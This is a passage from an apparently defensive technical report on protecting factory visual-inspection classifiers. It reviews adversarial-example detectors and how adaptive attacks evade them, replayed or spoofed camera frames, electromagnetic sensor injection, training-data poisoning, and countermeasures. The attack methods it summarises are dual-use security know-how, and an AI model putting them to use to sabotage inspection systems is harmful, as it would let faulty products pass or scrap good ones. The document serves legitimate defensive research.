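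### Why a score against a static attacker can mislead

A discriminator is usually a neural network, so it has the same weakness as the model it protects. An attacker with a copy of the discriminator can calculate how each pixel affects the suspicion score, just as they can for the inspection verdict.

In the earlier weighted-sum example with 160,000 pixels, changing every pixel by 1.6 grey levels was enough to get a faulty part passed. Suppose the detector is also a weighted sum, with weights of 0.001 or −0.001 that are unrelated to the inspection model's. For about half of the pixels, the change that raises the inspection score also lowers the suspicion score. If the attacker changes only those 80,000 pixels, by 3.2 grey levels each, the inspection score rises by 1 and the suspicion score falls by 1. Evading the detector doubles the change needed per pixel, but 3.2 grey levels is still too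 faint to see.

In real networks, the two goals can conflict much more than this. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector, trained only on clean images, that checks for inconsistencies between a classifier's layers. For 1,000 attacked images, the researchers compared the direction that misleads the classifier with the direction that lowers one of the detector's two component scores. The directions opposed each other in 99.8% of cases, with a median cosine of −0.76 (−1 is exactly opposite).

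Against static attackers on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was above 0.99 for FGSM and AutoAttack. Yun and colleagues then attacked the classifier and the detector together, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a detection threshold that flagged 5% of clean images. On 77% to 79% of the images, the classifier gave a wrong label and the detector raised no alarm. When they replaced the classifier with an adversarially trained one, the attack succeeded only about 7% of the time, so strengthening the inspection model may matter at least as much as adding a detector.

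Many studies still test only the static attacker. In the threat model of *VoteAlign* (2026), for example, the attacker optimises each image to fool the classifier, and the detectors score the finished images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already examined ten detection methods and concluded that adversarial images are much harder to detect than researchers had thought.

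### Metzen's adaptive test

Metzen and colleagues included an adaptive attacker in their original study. They modified BIM so that each small step served both goals:

step = *α* · [(1 − *σ*) · sign(∇ₓ *L*_cls) + *σ* · sign(∇ₓ *L*_det)]

*L*_cls is the classifier's loss for the correct label, and *L*_det is the detector's loss for the label "attacked". Raising both makes the classifier more likely to be wrong and the detector more likely to accept the image. The number *σ* sets the balance between the two losses, from *σ* = 0, where the attacker ignores the detector, to *σ* = 1, where they ignore the classifier.

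The step size *α* was a quarter of a grey level. With *σ* = 0.3, a pixel moves by the full quarter level if the same direction serves both goals. If the goals conflict, it moves by only 0.1 levels, in the direction that misleads the classifier.

An attacker who cares only about the detector can fool it by leaving the image unchanged, so Metzen and colleagues counted only attacks that caused a wrong label. They tested on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and varied *σ*, the weight the attack gives to fooling the detector. When *σ* was 0.3 or 0.4, the detector did little better than guessing, while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%.

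Metzen and colleagues then retrained the detector against this attacker. They attacked each training image with a probability of one half, using a randomly chosen *σ* and the current version of the detector, so the attacks adapted as the detector improved. Training was stable, although they had expected that the detector and the attacks might keep undoing each other's progress. The retrained detector was right more than 70% of the time for every value of *σ*.

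That is an improvement, but it falls well short of what a factory needs. On an even mix of clean and attacked images, 70% accuracy could mean that the detector catches 70% of attacks and wrongly flags 30% of clean images. The test also used the same kind of attack that the detector was retrained on.

Metzen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the retrained detector was harder to fool. There may be fewer images that fool both networks, or such images may still exist but be harder to find by following gradients. Only the first would protect a factory against an attacker with a better search method.

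### RADAR: training the detector and leaving the inspection model alone

RADAR (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024, *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*) develops the same idea with stronger attacks and larger networks. The researchers left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate detector that takes the image itself as input. They used six standard networks (three VGGs and three ResNets) as classifiers, and also as detectors after giving them a new two-way output layer. The images came from CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes of ImageNet.

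The detectors were first trained on clean images and ordinary PGD attacks, then for 20 more passes with attacks aimed at both networks. These later attacks used orthogonal PGD, a version of PGD designed to advance one goal without undoing progress on the other. Each attack took 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

The table shows averages over the six detectors. An attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels the image and the detector, set to flag 5% of clean images, does not flag it.

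| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet (50 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before RADAR, static PGD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC before RADAR, adaptive attack | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AUROC after RADAR, adaptive attack | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Successful adaptive attacks before RADAR | 84% | 98% | 98% |
| Successful adaptive attacks after RADAR | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Before RADAR, the detectors were perfect against the static attacker but worse than guessing against the adaptive one. The adaptive attacker's images scored as less suspicious than clean ones. A factory could also flag images with unusually low scores, but an adaptive attacker could stop lowering the score once it was average.

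After training with RADAR, the detectors still caught static PGD, with an average AUROC of at least 0.98 on each dataset. Most also worked when the attack targeted a different classifier from the one used in training. If this holds for inspection models, a factory might not have to retrain the detector every time it updates the inspection model.

Lapid and colleagues argue that their method avoids the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean images because it leaves the classifier unchanged. The classifier does keep its accuracy on clean images, but the detector still raises false alarms. If it flagged 5% of clean images, the example line would have about 5,000 false alarms a day.

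### A larger budget should never make an attack weaker

Oddly, the attacks in RADAR generally succeeded less often as the budget grew. Their success rate reached 17% at some of the smaller budgets but did not exceed 6% against any detector at 16/255.

The strongest possible attack couldn't succeed less often with a larger budget. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels may also change it by only one or two, so any perturbation that works at a small budget is still available at a larger one. If Lapid and colleagues used the same trained detectors throughout, as they appear to have, their attack must have missed perturbations at 16/255 that would have worked. The detector that the attack fooled 17% of the time at a small budget is at least that vulnerable at every larger one.

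The step size may be part of the reason. Each step changed a pixel by up to 0.03, or nearly eight grey levels, about half the budget of 16/255. Such large steps would tend to keep the search away from very faint perturbations, which the detectors handled worst.

Lapid and colleagues also show that, after RADAR, the attacker's progress levels off early in the search, which they take as a sign that the detectors have become resilient. Progress would also level off if the search had got stuck. Attacks with smaller steps, many random starting points or no gradients could help to show which explanation is right.

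No published study seems to have re-tested RADAR in this way. A re-test would be worthwhile, because Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

The closest thing to a later challenge is an indirect one from Vashagh and Razavi-Far, who trained the verifier described earlier, a second classifier that checks the first one's label, against attacks on both networks. At an attack budget of 8/255, half of RADAR's, its AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.81 on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another collection of everyday photographs. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean images, it caught 39% to 47% of attacks aimed at both networks. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 22% to 29%.

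Almost all of this protection came from adaptive training. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, leaving out adaptive training reduced the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.01. But the protection didn't extend reliably to other attacks. When tested on an L2 attack it had not been trained on, the verifier caught 62% of the adversarial images on STL-10 but less than 3% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

The verifier's results show that the same basic approach can give much weaker protection. They don't show that RADAR's results are wrong, since the two designs differ. Until someone re-tests RADAR with stronger attacks, its near-perfect scores are probably best read as an upper limit on its performance.

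### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason for doubt. It proves that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier for perturbations half as large, though the classifier would be extremely slow.

For this proof, the detector and the inspection model count as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image *x* at distance *ε* if it labels *x* correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other image within *ε* of *x*.

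Now suppose an attacker changes *x* into *x̂*, moving it by at most *ε*/2. The new classifier receives only *x̂* and works as follows:

1. If the system accepts *x̂*, output its label.
2. If the system rejects *x̂*, search all the images within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for one that it accepts, and output that image's label.

The search can't come up empty. The clean original *x* is within *ε*/2 of *x̂*, and the system accepts it. The search may find a different accepted image *x*′ first, but that image can't be far from the original:

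*d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x̂*) + *d*(*x̂*, *x*′) ≤ *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε*

Here *d* is the distance between two images. Because the system is robust at distance *ε*, it correctly labels any image it accepts within that distance of *x*. The new classifier's answer is therefore correct, even though it does not identify the original image.

Suppose a pixel's original brightness is 100, *ε* is 8 and the attacker raises the brightness to 104. The search covers values from 100 to 108, a range that includes the original and stays within 8 levels of it.

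This works for every image on which the system is robust, so if the system is robust on 90% of images at 8/255, the new classifier is robust on at least 90% at 4/255.

Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes. If we send each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one. Similarly, the system can correct attacked images only up to half the distance at which it can detect them.

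Conversely, a classifier that is robust at *ε*/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at *ε*, by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within *ε*/2. This detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) use definitions from cryptography to reach a similar conclusion for classification, that defending by detection and defending by giving the right answer are equivalent.

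### What the theorem implies for strong claims

The theorem lets us check whether a detector's results are plausible by comparing them with those of the best robust classifier at half the detector's perturbation budget. This comparison is useful because robust classification is an older and better-tested field.

Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and the results of 12 implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. One detector's CIFAR-10 results, for example, implied a classifier with at least 75% accuracy under an L2 attack for which the record was 30%. The 12 also included the detector of Grosse and colleagues. Its results on handwritten digits implied at least 98% accuracy at a budget of 0.25, where the best classifier reached 94%.

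Most of these studies tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as if they covered every attack. One detector supposedly resisted MNIST perturbations larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. With perturbations that large, an attacker could turn one digit into another.

RADAR came later, but we can apply the same check. Its VGG-13 classifier mislabels 5.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the detector flags another 5%, and no adaptive attack succeeded at 16/255, so the system fails on at most about 11% of images. If the attacks tested were the strongest possible, the theorem would imply a classifier with about 89% accuracy at 8/255. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison, trained without extra data, reached 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255. Robust classifiers may have improved since then, but a lead this large would be a major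 advance, which Lapid and colleagues don't claim.

Provable results fit the theorem much better. One CIFAR-10 classifier is provably robust on 39% of images at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a separately developed detector is provably robust on 37% at 8/255.

### What the theorem leaves open

The weak point is the search, because there can be too many images to check. In a logo image with 79,200 pixels and a distance of 4/255, each pixel can take up to nine values, which gives up to 9 to the power of 79,200 images. Gradient methods could look for an image the detector accepts, but they might miss the only ones that exist. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if nobody can build a fast, robust classifier.

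Tramèr accepts this but doubts that it supports the detectors. Turning a detector into a classifier takes more computation but no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by a shortage of data, not computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but accuracy falls on new ones. The argument is reasonable but not a proof.

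It is also unclear how to apply the check in a factory, because nobody has published results for robust classification of Philips logos. Images of one product under constant lighting might be much easier to classify robustly than CIFAR-10 photographs, which would make a high detection rate less surprising. A factory could test this by adversarially training an inspection model on its own images, measuring the model's accuracy at half the attack budget, and comparing that with the detector's results.

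### Does it help to keep the detector secret?

All of this assumes that the attacker can study the detector. Metzen and colleagues point out that this is a stronger assumption than assuming access to the classifier's output. A system often has to show users its classifications, but it can hide the detector's output.

Yun and colleagues' results suggest that keeping the detector secret could make a large difference. They also tested an attack that uses no gradients and makes 1,000 queries to the classifier, without seeing the detector's output. The attack failed on 5.5% of images without the detector and on 97.6% with it. The same detector had stopped less than a quarter of the attacks that took it into account.

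Experimenting on the line would also be slow and risky. At one part every 0.86 seconds, 1,000 queries would take more than 14 minutes. If the detector flagged even 1% of them, it would raise about ten alarms. Staff might well notice ten extra alarms on a line with nine false alarms a day, but not on one with 3,800. A high false alarm rate therefore weakens the protection that secrecy gives.

Whether the detector stays secret depends on where it runs. If it runs on the industrial server, an intruder on that server can copy both the detector and the inspection model. A separate machine with separate passwords would be better, though it wouldn't stop an employee who had access to both machines.

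An attacker who can't copy the detector can practise on a substitute, as they could with the inspection model. To build one, they would need photographs of similar parts, which a hacked camera could supply, and a known method for making attacked copies. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) treats this as the most realistic attack against detectors of faked faces, because it needs no access to the target and only one attempt.

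Some evidence suggests that such attacks carry over between detectors. *RAID* (2025) attacked each of seven detectors of AI-generated images and tried the results on the other six. The attacks carried over mainly between detectors with related architectures, and detectors that were accurate on unaltered images were not necessarily robust. These detectors do a different job from those in a factory, and the allowed perturbations were large, at 16/255 and 32/255. Still, an attacker can probably imitate a detector adapted from a popular public network more easily than one with an unusual design.

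The particle-collision study, *Shapes are not enough*, shows that a detector can catch transferred attacks. Attacks made mostly on separately trained models fooled the target about 70% of the time, and adding a detector cut this to between 5% and 8%. But the attacks had been designed to fool classifiers, so the study does not show that a detector can withstand an attacker who has practised on a substitute detector.

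Theory doesn't settle whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage on a particular inspection task. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) consider an attacker with quadratically more computing power than the defender, roughly a trillion steps against a million. They prove that every learnable classification task then has either an attack that fools all such defenders or a defence that works.

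Even a modest rate of transfer could be enough for a saboteur. Suppose an attacker has copied the inspection model and can fool it reliably, but only 30% of their images get past the hidden detector. If the attempts were independent, five altered images would give them an 83% chance of getting at least one faulty part through. Those images would also raise an average of 3.5 flags, which would be easy to miss among thousands of false alarms. If staff checked every flagged part and investigated each suspicious one, the attacker would face a much bigger risk.

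Keeping the detector secret helps, especially against an outsider with little time, but a factory shouldn't rely on it. To measure how much protection secrecy gives, the factory could ask a separate team to train several substitute detectors without seeing the real one. The team would then design images to fool both the substitutes and the inspection model, and count how many also get past the real detector. A determined attacker might do better than the team, so the result would be a minimum estimate of the risk.

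## Which kinds of tampering can a discriminator not see?

A discriminator uses only the pixels it receives, so it can't detect tampering that leaves those pixels looking normal. The clearest case is a replay, in which an attacker records the camera's picture of a good part and later sends it to the server in place of the live picture of a faulty one. The inspection model correctly labels the recorded picture "good", but the part on the line is faulty. *Hardware-Assisted Security Enhancements for an FPGA-ARM Embedded Vision System in IoT Applications* (Sledevič and Andriukaitis, 2026) names replayed frames as a way to falsify inspection results.

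Better training wouldn't help a discriminator detect replayed recordings, because a recording of a clean image is itself a clean image. A discriminator that flags 3.8% of clean images would flag about 3.8% of recordings, and staff couldn't tell those flags from ordinary false alarms. An attacker with a copy of the detector could choose a recording that it accepts, and that recording would pass every time.

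The main trace of a replay is repetition. Sensor noise makes any two raw photographs slightly different, even if they show the same part. The server could store a fingerprint of each raw frame, calculated from all its pixels, and raise an alarm if the same fingerprint came up twice. At 32 bytes each, a day's fingerprints for the example line would take about 3 megabytes. The server would have to calculate them before thresholding, because thresholding could make pictures of two different good logos identical. This check needs very little computation or storage, but it only catches attackers careless enough to replay frames unchanged, because the slightest change to a frame changes its fingerprint.

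### Patches and marks on the part

If someone puts a patch or mark on the part, the photograph accurately shows what passed the camera. A discriminator trained on patches might still flag it, but the patches in the AEGIS tests existed only in image files. A printed patch would have gloss, shadows and blur from the lens.

The toaster sticker and the printed stop sign described earlier fooled models outside factories. There seems to be no published test of a patch on an inspected product. Using automotive camera hardware, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) showed in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* that a pattern can fool a classifier through one camera but not through others. With a second camera of a different type, the classifier might therefore give a different result and expose the patch.

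The mark also stays on the part, so this tampering is fairly easy to prove afterwards, but finding a marked part is harder. If 10 of the day's 100,000 parts carried a mark, staff who examined 1,000 at random would have about a 10% chance of finding any of the 10.

### Light and electromagnetic interference

An attacker near the camera can disturb the sensor itself. The simplest way is to shine a light into the lens, but Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, note that this needs a clear line of sight and tends to look suspicious. They instead tested electromagnetic interference on a professional camera of a type that factories use for automation and quality control. Its CCD (charge-coupled device) sensor passes the electric charge from all its pixels through one shared amplifier. Radio waves can add charge on the way, which brightens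 the pixels.

Köhler and colleagues put the camera in a shielded box, with a transmitter 3 centimetres away and a carton bearing two barcodes in view. For each combination of exposure and amplification, they collected 500 ordinary frames and 500 with interference. Without interference, the software read the barcodes more than 99% of the time once the picture was bright enough. In the worst case, interference cut that rate to 1%, although the noise in the picture was barely noticeable. Longer exposures reduced the effect.

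The low-power transmitter caused no substantial distortion from more than 50 centimetres away, although a stronger one would reach further. The attacker in this test also had no access to the camera's output, so they couldn't control where the noise appeared in the picture. On an inspection line, it would probably be much easier to get good parts rejected this way than to get one particular faulty part accepted.

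Two cameras with CMOS sensors, the more common type, were unaffected. However, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, produced noisy dots and strips of false colour by disturbing the cable between a CMOS sensor and a small computer.

A discriminator might flag such a picture, but it couldn't easily tell the interference from a faulty cable. Zhang and colleagues check the sensor's optically black pixels instead of the picture. A cover keeps light off these pixels, and the camera uses them as a reference for black. Their values should stay stable whatever the camera is pointing at, so the detector raises an alarm if one of them rises above a threshold *θ*.

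Suppose the interference raises a black pixel by *δ*, and let *N*(*v*) be the chance that ordinary noise stays at or below *v*. If the rows of the image are independent, an attack that alters *r* rows escapes detection with probability:

*N*(*θ* − *δ*)ʳ

If each tampered row had a 95% chance of staying below the threshold, an attack on 100 rows would go undetected about 0.6% of the time. But checking more rows also produces more false alarms. If ordinary noise pushed one row in 10,000 over the threshold, about 10% of clean images with 1,000 rows would trigger an alarm.

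At best, the detector's AUROC was 0.996 and its equal error rate was 0.027, so at one threshold it missed 2.7% of attacks and flagged 2.7% of clean images. On the example line, that is about 2,700 false alarms a day. The method needs no extra hardware if the camera sends its black pixels to the server.

Köhler and colleagues suggest another test that needs only software. At random moments, the camera takes a picture with its shortest exposure. The picture should be almost black, so any brightness probably comes from interference. Each test uses a frame, and bright surroundings or sensor noise can cause false alarms. A production line could reduce both problems by taking the test picture between parts, with the lamps off. Shielding the camera would also help, but a metal mesh in front of the sensor degrades the picture, and shielding traps heat.

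### Frames replaced on the network

GigE Vision is a common standard for sending pictures from industrial cameras over Ethernet. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, tested how well a receiver could detect false pictures on such a link. Their camera was in a test car, and they inserted whole frames, horizontal stripes and small patches to try to make the car stop for a stop sign or red light that wasn't there.

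Each picture travels as a series of packets. The first gives the frame's number, time, width and height, and most of the others carry pixels. The standard doesn't require the receiver to check that frame numbers rise in order, and some camera software doesn't do so. Peri and Wool built four checks on the packet data:

- The picture's size and format stay the same.
- Frame numbers rise in order.
- The time between frames matches the camera's frame rate.
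- The camera's times agree with an external clock.

Three more checks compare consecutive video frames. The frames shouldn't be almost identical, their colours shouldn't change suddenly, and distinctive points should move only slightly from one frame to the next.

When Peri and Wool sent the same false frame repeatedly, several checks raised an alarm. The size and format check did not, because the false frames copied the camera's settings. The frame number check missed the start of the attack and raised a false alarm when a packet got lost.

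They then tested the colour and movement checks on 10,000 pairs of frames from the car and 100,000 from a public collection of driving videos. On the car's own video, the colour check caught every full-frame stop sign with no false alarms. With a full-frame red light, the miss rate fell below 1% only when the false alarm rate exceeded 5%. Against small patches in the public videos, both checks did no better than guessing. They would also be poor at detecting a replay in a factory, because a recorded picture of a good logo looks much like the live picture before it.

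Peri and Wool therefore added an active defence. For every frame, the receiver asks the camera for a randomly chosen width and checks whether the picture that arrives has that width. With *b* random bits per frame, there are 2ᵇ possible widths, two pixels apart. Three bits give eight widths, from 1,936 pixels down to 1,922. The camera sometimes responds one frame late, so the receiver accepts either of the last two widths it requested. The chance of detecting a false frame with a fixed width is then:

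(1 − 1/2ᵇ)²

The table compares this with the results for 3,871 false frames sent during test drives:

| Random bits | Possible widths | Expected detection rate | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 17% |
| 2 | 4 | 56% | 43% |
| 3 | 8 | 77% | 73% |

The width check works well in a car, where a false sign has to stay in view for about 2.6 seconds, or 52 frames. With three random bits, the longest undetected run was equivalent to 0.2 seconds. In a factory, a single frame can decide whether a part passes, so about 27% of false frames would succeed with three bits. But an attacker who replaced ten frames would have only about a two in a million chance of avoiding an alarm, if the attempts were independent. Six bits would raise the expected detection rate to 97%, but the picture could lose up to 126 columns at its edge. The study gives no false alarm rate for the width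 check.

The discriminator doesn't detect a stripe or patch inserted into a genuine frame, because the whole frame still has the right width. But if the inserted rows have the wrong length, their content slants across the picture and can change colour. In the car, this usually prevented the software from recognising the sign. On a production line, a slanted stripe across a logo would probably look like a defect. The defence might therefore stop faulty parts from passing, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from getting good ones scrapped.

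Peri and Wool acknowledge that an attacker could defeat the defence by reading the width requests and keeping a false frame ready for each width.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons the training data can leave the live images clean. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* also tested altered training images, using a popular object detection model trained on industrial steel images. The altered images had little effect on accuracy, even when more than half of the images in a class were poisoned, whereas the false labels described earlier did serious damage with less than 12% of the data mislabeled.

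The more dangerous kind of poisoning therefore changes only the labels and leaves the images unaltered. A discriminator for each class, like those Smutny used to audit training images, might find some of the mislabeled images.

People can also recheck the labels. If 12% are false, checking 50 random images gives a 99.8% chance of finding at least one false label, and takes less than seven minutes at eight seconds an image. If only 1% are false, a 95% chance requires about 300 images, or 40 minutes. Subtle changes, such as a box drawn slightly too small around a defect, would take longer to check. The factory could then store a fingerprint of the approved images and labels on a separate machine and compare it with the data before each retraining.

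### Checks that do not rely on the pixels

Four other checks use evidence from outside the original picture. The table shows what each could detect, though none would reveal poisoned training data.

| Check | Replayed or replaced frame | Interference at the sensor | Mark on the part | Perturbation added on the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed frames | Yes, if each signature is fresh | Only after signing | No | Only before verification |
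| Protocol monitoring | Only if the packet data is wrong | No | No | No |
| Second camera | Yes, if the attacker controls only one | Often | Sometimes | Only with a separate server |
| Power measurement | No | Untested | Untested | Yes, in tests on small processors |

**Signed frames.** The camera calculates a code from the pixels and a secret key, and sends it with the picture. The receiver has the same key and repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed even one pixel on the way, the codes won't match. (Strictly, this is a message authentication code, since a true signature uses a different key for checking.)

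*Implementation of an Image Tampering Detection System with a CMOS Image Sensor* (Oyama, Hagizaki and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences between the sensor's pixels. The receiver checks the code in a protected part of its processor, which malware in the ordinary operating system can't reach. In tests, the codes matched for unaltered pictures but not for altered ones. Processing the pixels in small blocks cut the extra memory needed in the sensor from about 3 million bits to 576.

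A code that covers only the picture doesn't prevent replays, because a recorded picture comes with its own valid code. The code should also cover a frame counter, or a random number that the server sends with each picture request.

Signing should cause very few false alarms, because the codes differ only if the data has changed. The main cost is equipment, either cameras that can sign or a small signing device beside each camera. The factory would also need someone to manage the keys. Peri and Wool describe an authenticated connection as more comprehensive than varying the width, but much more complex.

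Sledevič and Andriukaitis monitored the camera protocol by programming a chip that receives an industrial camera's images to check frame numbers, timing and checksums. In runs of 100,000 frames, the chip detected every replay with a false alarm rate of 0.2%, and 99.98% of altered frames with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. On the example line, the replay check would raise about 200 false alarms a day. All the security functions together used about 1.6% of the chip's logic and didn't slow the camera.

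The tests were fairly easy. They simulated replays by repeating or reordering frame numbers, so an old picture with a new number and normal timing would go undetected. They altered frames by flipping random bits. An ordinary checksum uses no secret key, so an attacker who can change both the picture and its checksum can make them match.

A second camera gives the factory independent evidence about the part itself. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) applies this idea to robots, using an overhead camera to estimate a robot's joint angles. A mismatch with the reported angles can expose replayed sensor data. The method assumes that nobody can tamper with the camera, which may not hold on an inspection line. Besides the separate connection suggested earlier, the second camera should ideally have a different type of sensor from the first, though Köhler and colleagues warn that an attacker could still interfere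 with both.

Besides the extra hardware, the factory would have to deal with parts that the two cameras' models classified differently. If each model misclassified 1% of parts, and never the same ones, this would happen about 2,000 times a day.

In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) measured the power a small processor used while calculating a network's last layer. An adversarial image tends to produce unusual values inside the network, which slightly changes the power pattern. For each class, they recorded the patterns of clean inputs, chose one as a reference and measured how closely the others matched it. The detector flags a new input if its pattern matches the predicted class's reference unusually badly or well.

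The tests used three small networks, two for images and one for spoken commands, on two microcontrollers. Across 318,400 clean and attacked inputs, the detector missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. If half of those inputs were clean, and the clean ones were independent of each other, the false alarm rate would be below about 0.002%, or about two false alarms a day on the example line.

The published formula doesn't fit that result. It is a one-sample t-test, which divides the difference between the new match and the clean average by *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation and *n* is the number of clean measurements. With 100 measurements, the stated threshold would flag any input more than about half a standard deviation from the average, including over 60% of clean inputs. The software presumably used a different calculation.

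The test against an informed attacker was also weak. The attacker made each perturbation fainter until the alarm stopped, but didn't search for one that kept the power pattern normal.

The method needs only a resistor in the power supply and a converter to record the voltage. Running the analysis on the microcontroller adds about 1.6 milliseconds per image. Sending the data to another processor over the slowest connection considered would bring the total to 0.87 seconds, slightly longer than the time between parts on the example line. The factory would have to repeat the clean measurements whenever it changed the model or hardware, and periodically as the device aged. The method might suit a camera with a small built-in processor, but an industrial server runs many programs at once, and their power use could hide the signal.
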